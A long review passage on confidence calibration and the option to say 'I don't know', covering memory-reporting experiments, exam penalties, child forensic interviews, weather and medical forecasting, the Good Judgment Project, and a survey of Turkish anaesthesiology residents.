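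None of these recent trials settles whether gains last or carry over to other subjects. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier research for relying on students with little reason to master the task, and on single sessions that can't distinguish a lasting gain from a temporary increase in care. Forecasting tournaments, in which people make predictions for months and learn the outcomes, avoid some of these limits. The retest of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 15 participants came after an unusually long delay for a laboratory experiment, and it suggests that the caution can last for months, at least on questions as difficult as those used in the training.

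### Confidence before taking an AI's advice

People increasingly also use calibration to decide whether to trust their own answer or an AI's. Someone who is too sure of a wrong answer may reject correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. In experiments published in 2024, Shuai Ma and colleagues calibrated participants' confidence in their own judgement before the participants used an AI system's advice. Under-reliance fell, but over-reliance did not.

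A general drop in self-confidence would have this effect, because people who trust themselves less follow advice more often and so accept more of the correct suggestions they would once have rejected. It wouldn't help them reject wrong suggestions, because to do that they need to recognise the particular cases in which they are right and the AI is wrong.

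## Experiments that permit or train people to say "I don't know"

In most calibration experiments, participants had to answer every question. Outside the laboratory, a witness or a student can often withhold an answer, and the reliability of what they say depends on which answers they give. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed a model of this choice and a way to measure its parts separately.

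### Retrieving, judging and reporting

In the model, a person who hears a question retrieves the best answer they can find and judges how likely it is to be right. They report the answer if this probability reaches a threshold and otherwise withhold it. They set the threshold according to the penalty for an error relative to the reward for a right answer, as under the scoring rules described earlier. A person may do badly because they remember little, misjudge how likely their answers are to be right, or choose a threshold that doesn't suit the penalty.

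Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person who would get half of all questions right if forced to answer. In one version, this person's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. If the person answers only when at least 50% confident, selective risk falls from 50% to 25%, and the number of right answers per 100 questions falls from 50 to 41. Raising the threshold to 90% lowers the risk to 5% but also lowers the number of right answers to 17.

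Someone who always knows whether their answer is right can withhold every wrong answer and keep every right one. If a person's confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, they are in effect withholding at random, and half the answers they give are still wrong.

### What students withheld and what it cost

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first Roman emperor. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. Everyone first answered all the questions, guessing if necessary, and stated their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again and could leave questions blank. For some students, only a random sample of 15 questions counted, with one shekel earned for a right answer and one lost for a wrong one. For the others, every answer counted, and a wrong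 one lost ten shekels.

| Test | Condition | Right, of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Must answer | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Written answers | Penalty of 1 | 38.0% | 23.6% |
| Written answers | Penalty of 10 | 38.5% | 11.9% |
| Five options | Must answer | 63.5% | 36.5% |
| Five options | Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 15.6% |
| Five options | Penalty of 10 | 43.6% | 8.9% |

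With written answers and the smaller penalty, students withheld about half their answers. Per 100 questions, they avoided roughly 42 errors and gave up about 9 right answers. The tradeoff was worse on the multiple-choice test, where they avoided about 28 errors and gave up 16 right answers. One reason is that a blind guess among five options is right one time in five, so some of the withheld answers would have been right by luck.

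The students who faced the larger penalty happened to know more from the start, so the table makes it look as if the penalty lost them almost no right answers. After adjusting for this difference, Koriat and Goldsmith found that raising the penalty from one point to ten lowered selective risk from about 19% to 11% and right answers from about 45 to 39 per 100 questions. Students therefore lost roughly one right answer for each extra error they avoided, which is a good trade when the penalty for an error is ten points but pointless when it is one.

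The same pattern had appeared in experiments they published in 1994. Letting participants skip questions, with a penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one, lowered selective risk by 19 percentage points and the share of questions answered correctly by only 3. Other participants stood to lose all their winnings for a single wrong answer. This lowered selective risk by another 15 points, but it also lowered the share of questions answered correctly by another 13. A quarter of these participants made no errors.

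The whole improvement in the 1996 experiment came from participants choosing which answers to report. Money did not improve their memory, since only about 1% of the answers changed between the two rounds, and the changes were as likely to be for the worse as for the better.

When a student gave one right and one wrong written answer with different levels of confidence, they were more confident in the right one about 94% of the time. On the multiple-choice test, the figure was 84%. The students followed their confidence very closely when deciding whether to answer or withhold. A simple confidence threshold for each student correctly predicted 92% of these decisions.

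The average threshold was about 61% under the smaller penalty and 84% under the larger one. For a perfectly calibrated person, the best thresholds would have been 50% and 91%. The students therefore responded to the penalty in the right direction, but not strongly enough. (The estimates are upper limits, so the true thresholds may have been slightly lower.)

### When wrong answers feel right

In their second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith kept the penalty at one point and changed the questions. Thirty students took a test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, which tend to make people confident in a wrong answer. For example, many people name Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia, and they may name Mozart or Beethoven instead of Schubert as the composer of the "Unfinished Symphony".

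The deceptive questions were also harder. To separate difficulty from deception, the researchers made another set from ordinary questions and others so obscure that almost no answer came to mind. When students had to answer every question, they did about equally badly on this set and the deceptive one.

| Questions | Right when forced to answer | Right when free to withhold | Selective risk when free |
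|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| Ordinary and obscure | 11% | 9% | 37% |
| Deceptive | 12% | 8% | 79% |

Students knew as little about the obscure questions as about the deceptive ones, but withholding answers worked far better on the obscure questions because students could tell that they didn't know. On the deceptive questions, four out of five answers they chose to give were wrong. They needed half to be right to break even, so they would have done better to leave all the deceptive questions blank.

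Students required about the same confidence to report an answer to deceptive questions (63%) as to ordinary ones (68%), so they were not answering more recklessly. But their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. Right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones in about 95% of pairs for ordinary questions, but in only 63% for deceptive ones, where chance would give 50%. Students still relied on their confidence to decide what to report, presumably because they had nothing better. Permission to say "I don't know" and a reason to use it therefore do little to help people who don't feel any doubt.

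The opposite failure also occurs. Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat's *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting* reviews studies in which some older adults and people with schizophrenia followed their own confidence less consistently when deciding whether to answer. Such people may have justified doubts and answer anyway, so training them to notice doubt would not address the problem.

The order of the tasks may also matter. Half of the 30 students first answered every question and rated their confidence, then set an average threshold of 75% on the later test. The other half started with the test that let them withhold answers, and their average threshold was 56%. The difference was clear only for deceptive questions, but it suggests that having to answer every question and rate their confidence may make people choosier afterwards. If so, the experiments overstate how selective people are when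 nobody has asked them to think about their confidence.

### Penalties on SAT questions

A test score alone can hide differences in when people choose not to answer. Goldsmith and colleagues imagine two students who take a 100-question exam that deducts a quarter of a point for each error. One answers every question and gets 20 wrong, while the other answers only 75 and gets them all right. Both score 75, but someone could rely on only the second student's answers without checking them.

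Philip Higham used the same kind of penalty in two experiments published in 2007, with questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test. Some participants lost 0.25 points for each error and others lost 4. With the smaller penalty, the best threshold for answering is a 20% chance of being right. A blind guess on a question with five options meets that threshold, so there is no reason to leave anything blank. With the larger penalty, it makes sense to withhold any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right.

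In the first experiment, Higham asked participants to go back to the questions they had left blank and give a best guess, to find out what they had held back. This gave them a second look at the hardest questions, which could distort the comparison. In the second experiment, participants therefore answered every question once, on a computer, and marked each answer either "go for points" or "guess", with guesses neither earning nor losing points. According to a later paper by Higham and two colleagues, both methods produced very similar results. Goldsmith and colleagues count the work among several studies in which people set a stricter threshold for answering when errors carried larger penalties.

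Higham's results also fitted a model in which every answer feels correct to some degree, rather than the usual assumption behind such penalties, that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. In this model, right answers feel more correct than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages measures discrimination, or how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones. The level of felt correctness above which a person "goes for points" measures willingness to answer.

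In the second experiment, some participants also learned whether their answers were right. Higham thought that after this feedback participants felt as sure as before but attached lower numbers to the feeling. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, found it more plausible that they became less sure, then lowered their threshold so that they could still answer a reasonable number of questions. The experiment did not provide the average confidence figures that would help decide between these explanations. Calibration training raises the same doubt, since it may change only the numbers people write down.

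### Learning to withhold less

On some tests people already admit ignorance too often, although training usually aims to make them do it more. Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, calculated how many answers each student should have withheld to get the best score, based on the student's discrimination, the share of questions they could answer correctly, and the penalty. After each test, the researchers told each student this number and had them move answers between "go for points" and "guess" until they matched it, without changing the answers themselves.

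In one experiment, 24 students answered true-or-false questions with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. They withheld 32% of their answers, though withholding 12% would have given the highest score. They scored 43% of the maximum at first and 48% after changing which answers they withheld. Answering everything would have scored 45%. In another experiment, 48 students answered questions with two options and withheld 24% of their answers, when withholding 10% would have been best. Their score rose from 54% to 61%, compared with 58% for answering everything.

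These students had not been using all their knowledge. In the two-option experiment, 57% of the answers they first marked as guesses were right, so with a one-point penalty they would have gained by counting them all. They did even better by choosing which to count, as only 41% of the answers they left marked as guesses were right. They could recognise their better guesses without being taught, and only needed to know how many to risk.

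A third experiment tested whether the lesson carried over. Each of 48 students took three tests with four options per question and a penalty of a third of a point for each wrong answer. After the second test, half of them were told how many answers they should have withheld on the first, and had to apply that number to the second. Their scores rose, but not above what they would have got by answering everything. On the third test, without further guidance, they withheld fewer answers than before but were still too cautious, while the other students' behaviour stayed the same. Ordinary practice seems to help even less. In an earlier study by Higham and Arnold, psychology students withheld 25% of their answers when 10% would have been best, and the gap hardly changed over three exams.

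Arnold and colleagues call this habit underconfidence, but they define it by the number of answers withheld, not by the confidence people state. Someone could be well calibrated and still withhold too many answers because they dislike losing points. A lower threshold for answering would help such a person. It would not have helped the Haifa students who faced deceptive questions, because they were already giving too many wrong answers.

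### Preparing witnesses for questions without answers

Exam questions have right answers, but an interviewer who did not see a crime may ask a witness about something that never happened. If the robbers said nothing about where they were going, any destination the witness names will be wrong. The most useful reply is "They didn't say." "I don't know" is safer than a guess, but it could also mean that the witness has forgotten.

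Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, tried to improve such replies with two to four minutes of training. They showed 54 students a five-minute video of a burglary and police chase. After writing or saying what they remembered and spending 25 minutes on a word puzzle, half of the students learned to ask themselves five things before answering:

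- whether they have the information to answer the question fully
- what pieces of information come to mind
- where each piece comes from
- how certain they are of each piece
- what the best answer is

They practised on two easy questions and kept a card with the prompts during the interview. The interviewer then asked everyone ten questions about details in the video, such as what was written on the back of a robber's vest, and ten about plausible details that were not in it. All the students knew they could say "I don't know".

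The training might have worked only by making students suspect trick questions. To check this, Scoboria and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 other students. Instead of the training, half heard a warning that some questions might have no answer. The table gives the average number of each kind of reply to the 20 questions. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from these averages, with a correct "that wasn't in the video" counted as a right answer.

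| Group | Right details | Right rejections | Wrong | "Don't know" | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 70% | 34% |
| Untrained | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 74% | 42% |
| Warned | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 73% | 38% |
| Not warned | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 82% | 37% |

The warning led students to say "I don't know" more often but did not make their answers more reliable. They gave slightly fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct details and fewer correct rejections, and selective risk hardly changed. The effect was nearly the same as withholding answers at random in the earlier example of 100 questions.

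The training worked better. Trained students gave 2.0 wrong answers to the ten unanswerable questions, compared with 3.0 for untrained students, and mostly replaced those errors with correct rejections. They said "I don't know" to these questions no more often than untrained students did. On the answerable questions, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Selective risk fell by 8 points at nearly the same coverage, as would be expected if the students had become better at telling what they had seen from what they hadn't.

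Comparing the two experiments weakens this conclusion somewhat. The unwarned students in the second experiment received the same treatment as the untrained students in the first, but they rejected 5.0 unanswerable questions rather than 3.9, slightly more than the trained students did. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore come from the untrained group doing unusually badly, although the trained students made the fewest errors of all four groups. The first experiment also can't show which of the five prompts mattered, or whether witnesses would use them without a card in hand.

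Explaining what "I don't know" means may also help. In an earlier experiment by Scoboria and Fisico, adults who were encouraged to use the phrase avoided more unanswerable questions. When the interviewer also explained its different meanings, this helped them say why they weren't answering, and they correctly rejected more of these questions.

### Telling children that they may say "I don't know"

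Children have an extra reason to guess. Adults often ask them questions the adults can already answer, such as what colour their father's shoes are, so a child may assume that every question has an answer and that the adult expects to hear it. In one experiment, children felt obliged to answer nonsensical yes-or-no questions and answered most of them, though they later judged 92% of the same questions to be silly.

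*An Examination of "Don't Know" Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* (Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which adults and children had to answer misleading questions by choosing one of two options. At a second interview, the participants repeated the false information as part of what they had experienced. Some may become more confident in it over time. Interview guidelines therefore tell police officers and social workers to explain at the start that a child may say "I don't know".

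Experiments generally support this advice, but with conditions. Several early studies found that children aged 4 to 10 said "I don't know" more often after an adult encouraged it. According to Earhart and colleagues, other studies, including one by Mulder and Vrij in 1996, found that such instructions increased "don't know" replies to misleading questions but didn't change replies to other questions. This is better than a general increase in "don't know" replies, because the children held back mainly where an answer was likely to be wrong.

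Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, found a similar pattern among children aged 6 and 8 who had taken part in a classroom event. Instructions before the interview led the younger children to say "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions without reducing their correct answers to the others. The children must already have had some sense of which questions they could answer, and the pressure to reply had kept them from using it.

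In a second experiment, Waterman and Blades let children describe the event in their own words before questioning them. The children then gave more appropriate "don't know" replies to unanswerable yes-or-no questions, and the younger ones also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. A higher threshold for answering can't explain the additional correct answers, because it would have reduced their number or left it unchanged. Describing the event first apparently improved the children's grasp of what they remembered.

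Other researchers, including Peterson and Grant in 2001 and Ellis and colleagues in 2003, found little or no benefit from instructions. Earhart and colleagues point out that these studies gave children no chance to practise. The effects were strongest when interviewers asked something the child couldn't know, such as the name of the interviewer's dog, and let the child practise saying "I don't know". The rule may mean little to a child who hears it once in a list of other rules.

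A child who has just earned approval for saying "I don't know" in practice may start using it to avoid answering questions. Some protocols therefore add a practice question the child can answer. Practising both replies teaches the child to distinguish knowing from not knowing, whereas practising only on unanswerable questions might teach just the phrase.

Practice may not explain the conflicting results. A thesis from Wellington, *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, tested 93 children aged 5 to 12 two to three weeks after a staged event at their school. Groups of children practised the rules in ways that resembled the coming interview to different degrees. The type of practice made no significant difference to their use of "I don't know" on difficult questions or to the general accuracy of their accounts. A comparison group that neither heard nor practised any rules differed from the others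 in saying "I don't understand", but not in saying "I don't know". With so few children in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that more realistic practice is enough.

Age and the wording of questions probably account for some of the disagreement. The instruction in the first Waterman and Blades experiment helped mainly the younger children, so a study of older ones might find no benefit. Questions that offer a choice, such as "Was it red or blue?", make guessing easy, while a child who doesn't remember has to invent an answer to a question such as "What colour was it?" A test made up mostly of answerable questions would also show little effect, because "I don't know" would rarely be the right reply. Rewards matter for children as they do for adults. In experiments by Claudia Roebers and her colleagues, children said "I don't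 know" to more unanswerable questions when right answers earned rewards and wrong ones brought penalties.

### Records of real interviews

Earhart and colleagues studied interviews in which the interviewer badly needed answers, whereas interviewers in laboratory studies have no stake in them. They used transcripts of 76 interviews from the 1990s in which police officers and social workers in England and Wales questioned children aged 4 to 13 about alleged sexual abuse. In half of the interviews, the child was told that it was all right to say "I don't know". The researchers matched these as closely as they could with the other half on the child's age, the severity of the alleged abuse, whether it had happened more than once, and the child's relationship to the accused.

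The instruction made no difference. Children who heard it said "I don't know", or something similar, 7.05 times on average, and those who didn't said it 7.08 times. Both groups replied this way to only about 6% of the interviewers' questions and comments. As in the laboratory, the rate varied with the form of the question. Children answered "don't know" to about 8% of questions beginning with words such as "who" or "when", compared with 4% of questions that offered options.

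None of these children had practised the rule, which may be why it had no effect. Another possible reason is that the interviewers refused to accept nearly 30% of the "don't know" replies, usually by ignoring them and asking about the same thing again. In 69% of these cases, the next question was more leading than the one before, and children then gave an answer 81% of the time. Interviewers who had explained the rule refused "don't know" replies as often as those who hadn't. A child who heard the rule and then saw the interviewer disregard it had good reason to conclude that it didn't apply.

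Nothing in the transcripts suggested that children said "I don't know" to mean "I don't want to talk about it", though interviewers may have suspected this. After allowing for interview length, children who said it more often gave at least as many details as the others. But nobody could check the children's accounts against what had happened, so the study can't show whether their "don't know" replies were honest or whether the answers they gave under pressure were wrong. The interviews also relied heavily on narrow questions, and better interviewers might get more from the same instruction.

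## Records from forecasting, medicine and examinations

In some jobs, people regularly estimate how likely something is and later learn whether it happened. Their records show how well calibrated those estimates are. Writers on overconfidence often contrast weather forecasters, who are very well calibrated, with doctors, who are poorly calibrated.

### Chances of rain and chances of pneumonia

The US National Weather Service began adding a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes experiments at four of the Service's offices, in which forecasters gave probabilities of rain and ranges for the temperature. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) drew on both routine forecasts and experiments in the United States,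 and concluded that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably, meaning with good calibration. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, when forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time.

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009; first published in 1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, followed physicians treating patients with possible pneumonia at an outpatient clinic. The Behavioural Insights Team, relying on a 2014 article by Morgan, says that nine physicians made more than 1,500 diagnoses and were right only about 20% of the time when they were 80% sure.

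Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that doctors overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but that isn't always overconfidence. A doctor who gives patients a 30% chance of pneumonia when the true chance is 5% is 70% sure that each patient doesn't have it and will be right about 95% of them, so the doctor is underconfident. An overestimate shows overconfidence only when it is above 50%.

The doctors also recognised that some symptoms are stronger evidence of pneumonia than others, and they seemed to account properly for how common the disease was. Their estimates may therefore have ranked patients usefully, even though the numbers were too high. A clinic that knew how its past estimates compared with outcomes could correct for this by treating an estimate of 80% as 20%.

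The result also depends on what counts as pneumonia, which is usually harder to settle than whether it rained. Doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in 2,071 children before seeing a chest X-ray. When they put it above 75%, the X-ray showed definite pneumonia in 31% of cases, or 53% if probable cases are included.

### Is fast feedback the reason?

The Behavioural Insights Team attributes the difference between weather forecasters and doctors to feedback rather than talent. Forecasters made thousands of predictions and often learned the result within hours, while doctors typically waited much longer. This explanation is plausible, but the two professions differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faster feedback.

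The speed of feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a chest X-ray can show pneumonia on the day of the visit. A bigger problem may be that doctors get feedback on only some of their patients, whereas a forecaster finds out each day whether it rained. At one outpatient clinic, physicians used X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. They came to rely on signs that went with pneumonia among the patients they had X-rayed, although other signs predicted the disease better across all patients, and faster results from the same X-rays would not have corrected this.

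Experience doesn't always improve doctors' estimates, even when a test gives a definite result. Fifty-six paediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. Those with more training were better calibrated on the X-rays and better at telling positive from negative, but they were not consistently better on the throat cultures.

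Weather forecasters can also consult a computer forecast calculated from past weather before they state a probability, which may account for part of their good calibration. The physicians at the clinic had to weigh the symptoms themselves, and may have done so unevenly. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead report in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* that doctors misused normal findings in patients with a cough. A doctor who counts a fever as evidence for pneumonia but gives too little weight to a normal finding will tend to overestimate the risk. Doctors may make this mistake because patients emphasize what is wrong with them and because it is hard to reason about problems that are absent.

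Another explanation is that missing a case of pneumonia is worse than raising a false alarm. This should affect what a doctor does, but not the probability the doctor states. If a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary X-ray, ordering an X-ray makes sense whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 10%. A doctor can order the X-ray and still honestly put the chance at 20%. But a worried doctor may state a number high enough to justify the X-ray.

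Christensen-Szalanski found in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most physicians seemed to have a probability threshold above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia. The thresholds differed greatly between physicians, so two doctors who agreed on how likely a patient was to have pneumonia might treat the patient differently. This suggests that doctors can estimate a probability separately from deciding how to act on it, though it doesn't rule out that caution had already raised their estimates.

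Two other findings suggest that the harm of missing a case does not fully explain the errors. When 256 primary care physicians judged written descriptions of patients with coughs, they also overestimated the chance of pneumonia, although no patient could come to harm. (They may have brought the habit from the clinic.) *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) used doctors' predictions of how long patients would survive to try to separate what doctors believed from which errors they preferred to make. It concludes that they preferred to err by overestimating survival, but that their underlying beliefs were also poorly calibrated.

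### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

A better test would give people regular feedback and assign their training at random. A tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, came close to this. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of predictions from the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams. Its 2,860 forecasters made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The agency avoided questions that seemed too easy to predict.

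Forecasters gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%, and could update them as often as they liked. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score and ranked people on leaderboards. Forecasters could also decline questions, and the average forecaster declined most of them. Someone working alone who declined a question received the median score of the others in the same group, so it made sense to answer only if they expected to do better than the median.

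The researchers assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The training took about an hour, and forecasters completed it online before making any forecasts. It covered four habits:

- looking up how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances
- averaging several opinions, including one's own at different times
- using mathematical and statistical models where they fit
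- watching for common biases, including both overconfidence and excessive caution

Forecasters also took a short knowledge test, stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

The table compares the average confidence in the outcome that a forecaster thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

| Group | Confidence | Right | Overconfidence, in points |
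|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The Behavioural Insights Team and others report that the training halved overconfidence. This is correct for people working alone, whose overconfidence fell from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0. In teams it fell by three quarters, but from a lower starting point, and that difference was not statistically significant by itself. Both reductions were only about two percentage points, so "halved" suggests a larger change than most people would notice in a forecaster's work.

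About two thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from higher accuracy. Moore and colleagues can't say which of the four habits improved accuracy. Because forecasters chose their questions, the training may also have changed which ones they attempted.

The benefit of training stayed about the same throughout the forecasting year, which ran for roughly nine months, whereas most laboratory studies test people on the day they are trained. The Behavioural Insights Team describes the effect as "persisting into the following year", but Moore and colleagues claim only that an hour of training reduced overconfidence over the year that followed. They think regular feedback may have helped to preserve the benefit. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have lasted without it.

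*How does training reduce miscalibration?* (Karimi Motahhar and Gruca, 2021) examined the first forecasts of 307 people who worked alone in the tournament's first year, 137 of them trained. It measured how strongly the actual odds of an event rose as the forecast odds rose. A value of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means extreme forecasts are too extreme. Untrained forecasters scored 0.54. Training raised the score by 0.65, with a standard error of 0.39, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. If the effect is real, much of the benefit came from making extreme forecasts less extreme, as in the laboratory experiments with feedback.

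### What the tournament says about feedback and expertise

Even the untrained forecasters who worked alone were well calibrated. They were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with an average of about 9 in a review of earlier studies and 12 among the political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had followed for many years. Those experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term events in their own fields. The tournament's questions were also difficult, which usually makes overconfidence worse.

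Moore and colleagues suspect that scoring and prompt feedback made their forecasters well calibrated, as with weather forecasters. Their data give this only limited support. If people had learned calibration from feedback, they should have improved with experience, but the forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those in their third year were no better than those in their first. Whether they improved within a single year is less clear, because the paper reports an improvement in its results section but says in its discussion that there was none.

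Another explanation is incentives. Experts who appear in the media or sell books can gain from bold claims, as in Backus and Little's model. The tournament's forecasters gained nothing from sounding certain, and the leaderboard rewarded accuracy. They were also unusual in that about a quarter had doctorates and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts for $150 to $250 a year.

People were still overconfident when they claimed certainty. They said they were absolutely certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and those forecasts came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for forecasts made at 95% confidence. Participants who claimed certainty in the 1977 experiment on general knowledge were right about as often. Accuracy dropped between 95% confidence and certainty in all four groups, so the training did not remove the error. The drop was largest soon after a question opened, when little information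 was available.

As a question's closing date approached, forecasters became more confident and more accurate at about the same rate. But their ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with how accurate or well calibrated they were. In the second year, they placed themselves below the middle of the group on average, even though they were slightly too sure of their forecasts. Moore and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to notice that they know more than they did last month than to judge how their knowledge compares with other people's.

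### Football forecasts and matched students

In the 11-week football study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 153 students trained on general material in the app before predicting real games. Their modest improvement suggests that calibration training can carry over to another subject. The researchers also conclude that it can work without an expert instructor.

Their evidence comes from coarsened exact matching. Researchers divide each relevant characteristic into broad ranges, such as low, middle and high scores on an earlier test. They compare trained and untrained people who fall into the same range on every characteristic, and leave out anyone without a match. If students with high test scores were more likely to do the harder training, for example, the method would keep that difference from being mistaken for an effect of the app.

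Matching can only correct for what the researchers measured. Suppose two students have the same test scores, but one is more conscientious, spends longer on the harder training and thinks longer about each game. Researchers who matched these students would attribute the effect of conscientiousness to the app. Random assignment, which the tournament used, tends to balance even unmeasured traits. Leaving out unmatched students also shrinks an already small sample, and the result may not apply to them. The two experiments in which Martin and Mandel failed to improve calibration, also without an instructor, had many more participants (610 and 871).

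### A medical test with an "I do not know" option

Forecasters who state probabilities rarely have to say "I don't know", but a test can let people do either. Yanatma and Kaya (2026), in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, gave such a test to 206 Turkish anaesthesiology residents (doctors training in the specialty). In Turkey, two physicians must agree before a patient is declared brain dead, and one must be a specialist in anaesthesiology or intensive care. Many of the residents will soon take on that responsibility.

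The test had ten true-or-false statements and three short cases. For each statement, residents could either choose "true" or "false" and say whether they were confident, or answer "I do not know". This separates confident errors, which a doctor may act on, from unsure errors, which the doctor would probably check with a colleague. The table shows the replies to all 13 items. The figures for unsure answers are calculated from the published results.

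| Reply | Number | Share of replies | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 1,719 | 64% | 91% |
| Unsure answer | 841 | 31% | 72% |
| "I do not know" | 118 | 4% | – |

Confident errors made up 5.9% of all replies. Half of the residents made at least one, and 12 made three or more. Residents said "I do not know" less often than they gave a confident wrong answer, and they never said it about the three cases. But they marked most of their doubtful answers as unsure, so counting only the "I do not know" replies would greatly understate the uncertainty they admitted.

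The survey was not a real examination, and wrong guesses carried no penalty. If they did, whether residents should submit the answers they were unsure of would depend on the size of the penalty. The next table gives the average score per 100 items if residents submit all their answers, and if they replace every unsure answer with "I do not know".

| Answers submitted | Coverage | Selective risk | No penalty | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
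|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96% | 15% | 81 | 66 | 37 | −51 |
| Confident only | 64% | 9% | 58 | 52 | 41 | 5 |

The residents' unsure answers were right 72% of the time, so withholding them raises the score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 2.6 times the credit for a right answer. With a smaller penalty, residents who withheld them would lose points, as the students in Arnold and colleagues' experiments did when they withheld answers that were good enough to be worth giving.

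The residents were confident in 64% of their replies but right in 81%. Yanatma and Kaya describe them as underconfident, but perfectly calibrated residents could show the same gap. A calibrated resident who is 70% sure of an answer may reasonably tick "not confident", and will still be right 70% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that two levels of confidence are too few to measure calibration in the strict sense.

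Overall, confident answers were right much more often than unsure ones, but on some items confidence barely predicted accuracy. One case described a patient who bent a limb in response to pain. Such movements can come from the spinal cord after the brain has died, so they should not prevent a determination of brain death. Of the residents who were confident about this case, 69% were right, compared with 65% of those who were unsure.

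Confident residents did worse than unsure ones (69% right versus 77%) on the statement that at least 12 hours must pass between two neurological examinations. Some of these errors may not reflect ignorance, because Turkish regulations require the interval but current international guidance accepts a single examination in adults. Still, both items resemble the deceptive questions that Koriat and Goldsmith gave their students, and a resident who holds a specific false belief needs that belief corrected.

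General teaching may not be enough to reduce confident errors. Residents who had received formal instruction on brain death got 89% of the ten statements right, while the others got 79% right, but both groups made confident errors on about 6% of items. More senior residents knew more, and they were confident in 73% of their replies, compared with 45% for junior residents. Their confident answers were only slightly more reliable, since 9% were wrong, compared with 10.5% for junior residents. As they learned more, they seem to have become sure of more answers, so their confident errors did not become rarer. The residents were volunteers, and nobody assigned them to receive instruction, so these comparisons can't show what the teaching caused. The difference in knowledge also became statistically uncertain when the researchers left out 20 responses that apparently came from a single department.

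Only 18% of the residents felt prepared to take part in an actual determination of brain death once they qualified. Those who felt more prepared said they were confident in more of their answers, but they did not answer more questions correctly.

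## How listeners judge people and machines that admit uncertainty

In Backus and Little's model, experts bluff because they expect clients to think less of anyone who admits ignorance. Psychologists have tested whether listeners react this way. Most of their experiments compare a speaker who sounds sure with one who expresses doubt, and a few also let the listener find out who was right.

### Confidence before and after errors come to light

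Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. An adviser's confidence affected how much the students thought the adviser knew and, in the third experiment, how many of the predictions they believed had been right. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

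Trusting the more confident speaker is often reasonable when a listener has no other information, if most speakers are more confident when they know more. This rule misleads the listener when a speaker exaggerates their confidence, and the listener can discover the exaggeration only by learning whether the speaker's claims were correct.

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants compared two witnesses to a car accident. According to The Psychologist, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake did not concern the accident, but it showed that the confident witness's certainty was a poor guide to accuracy.

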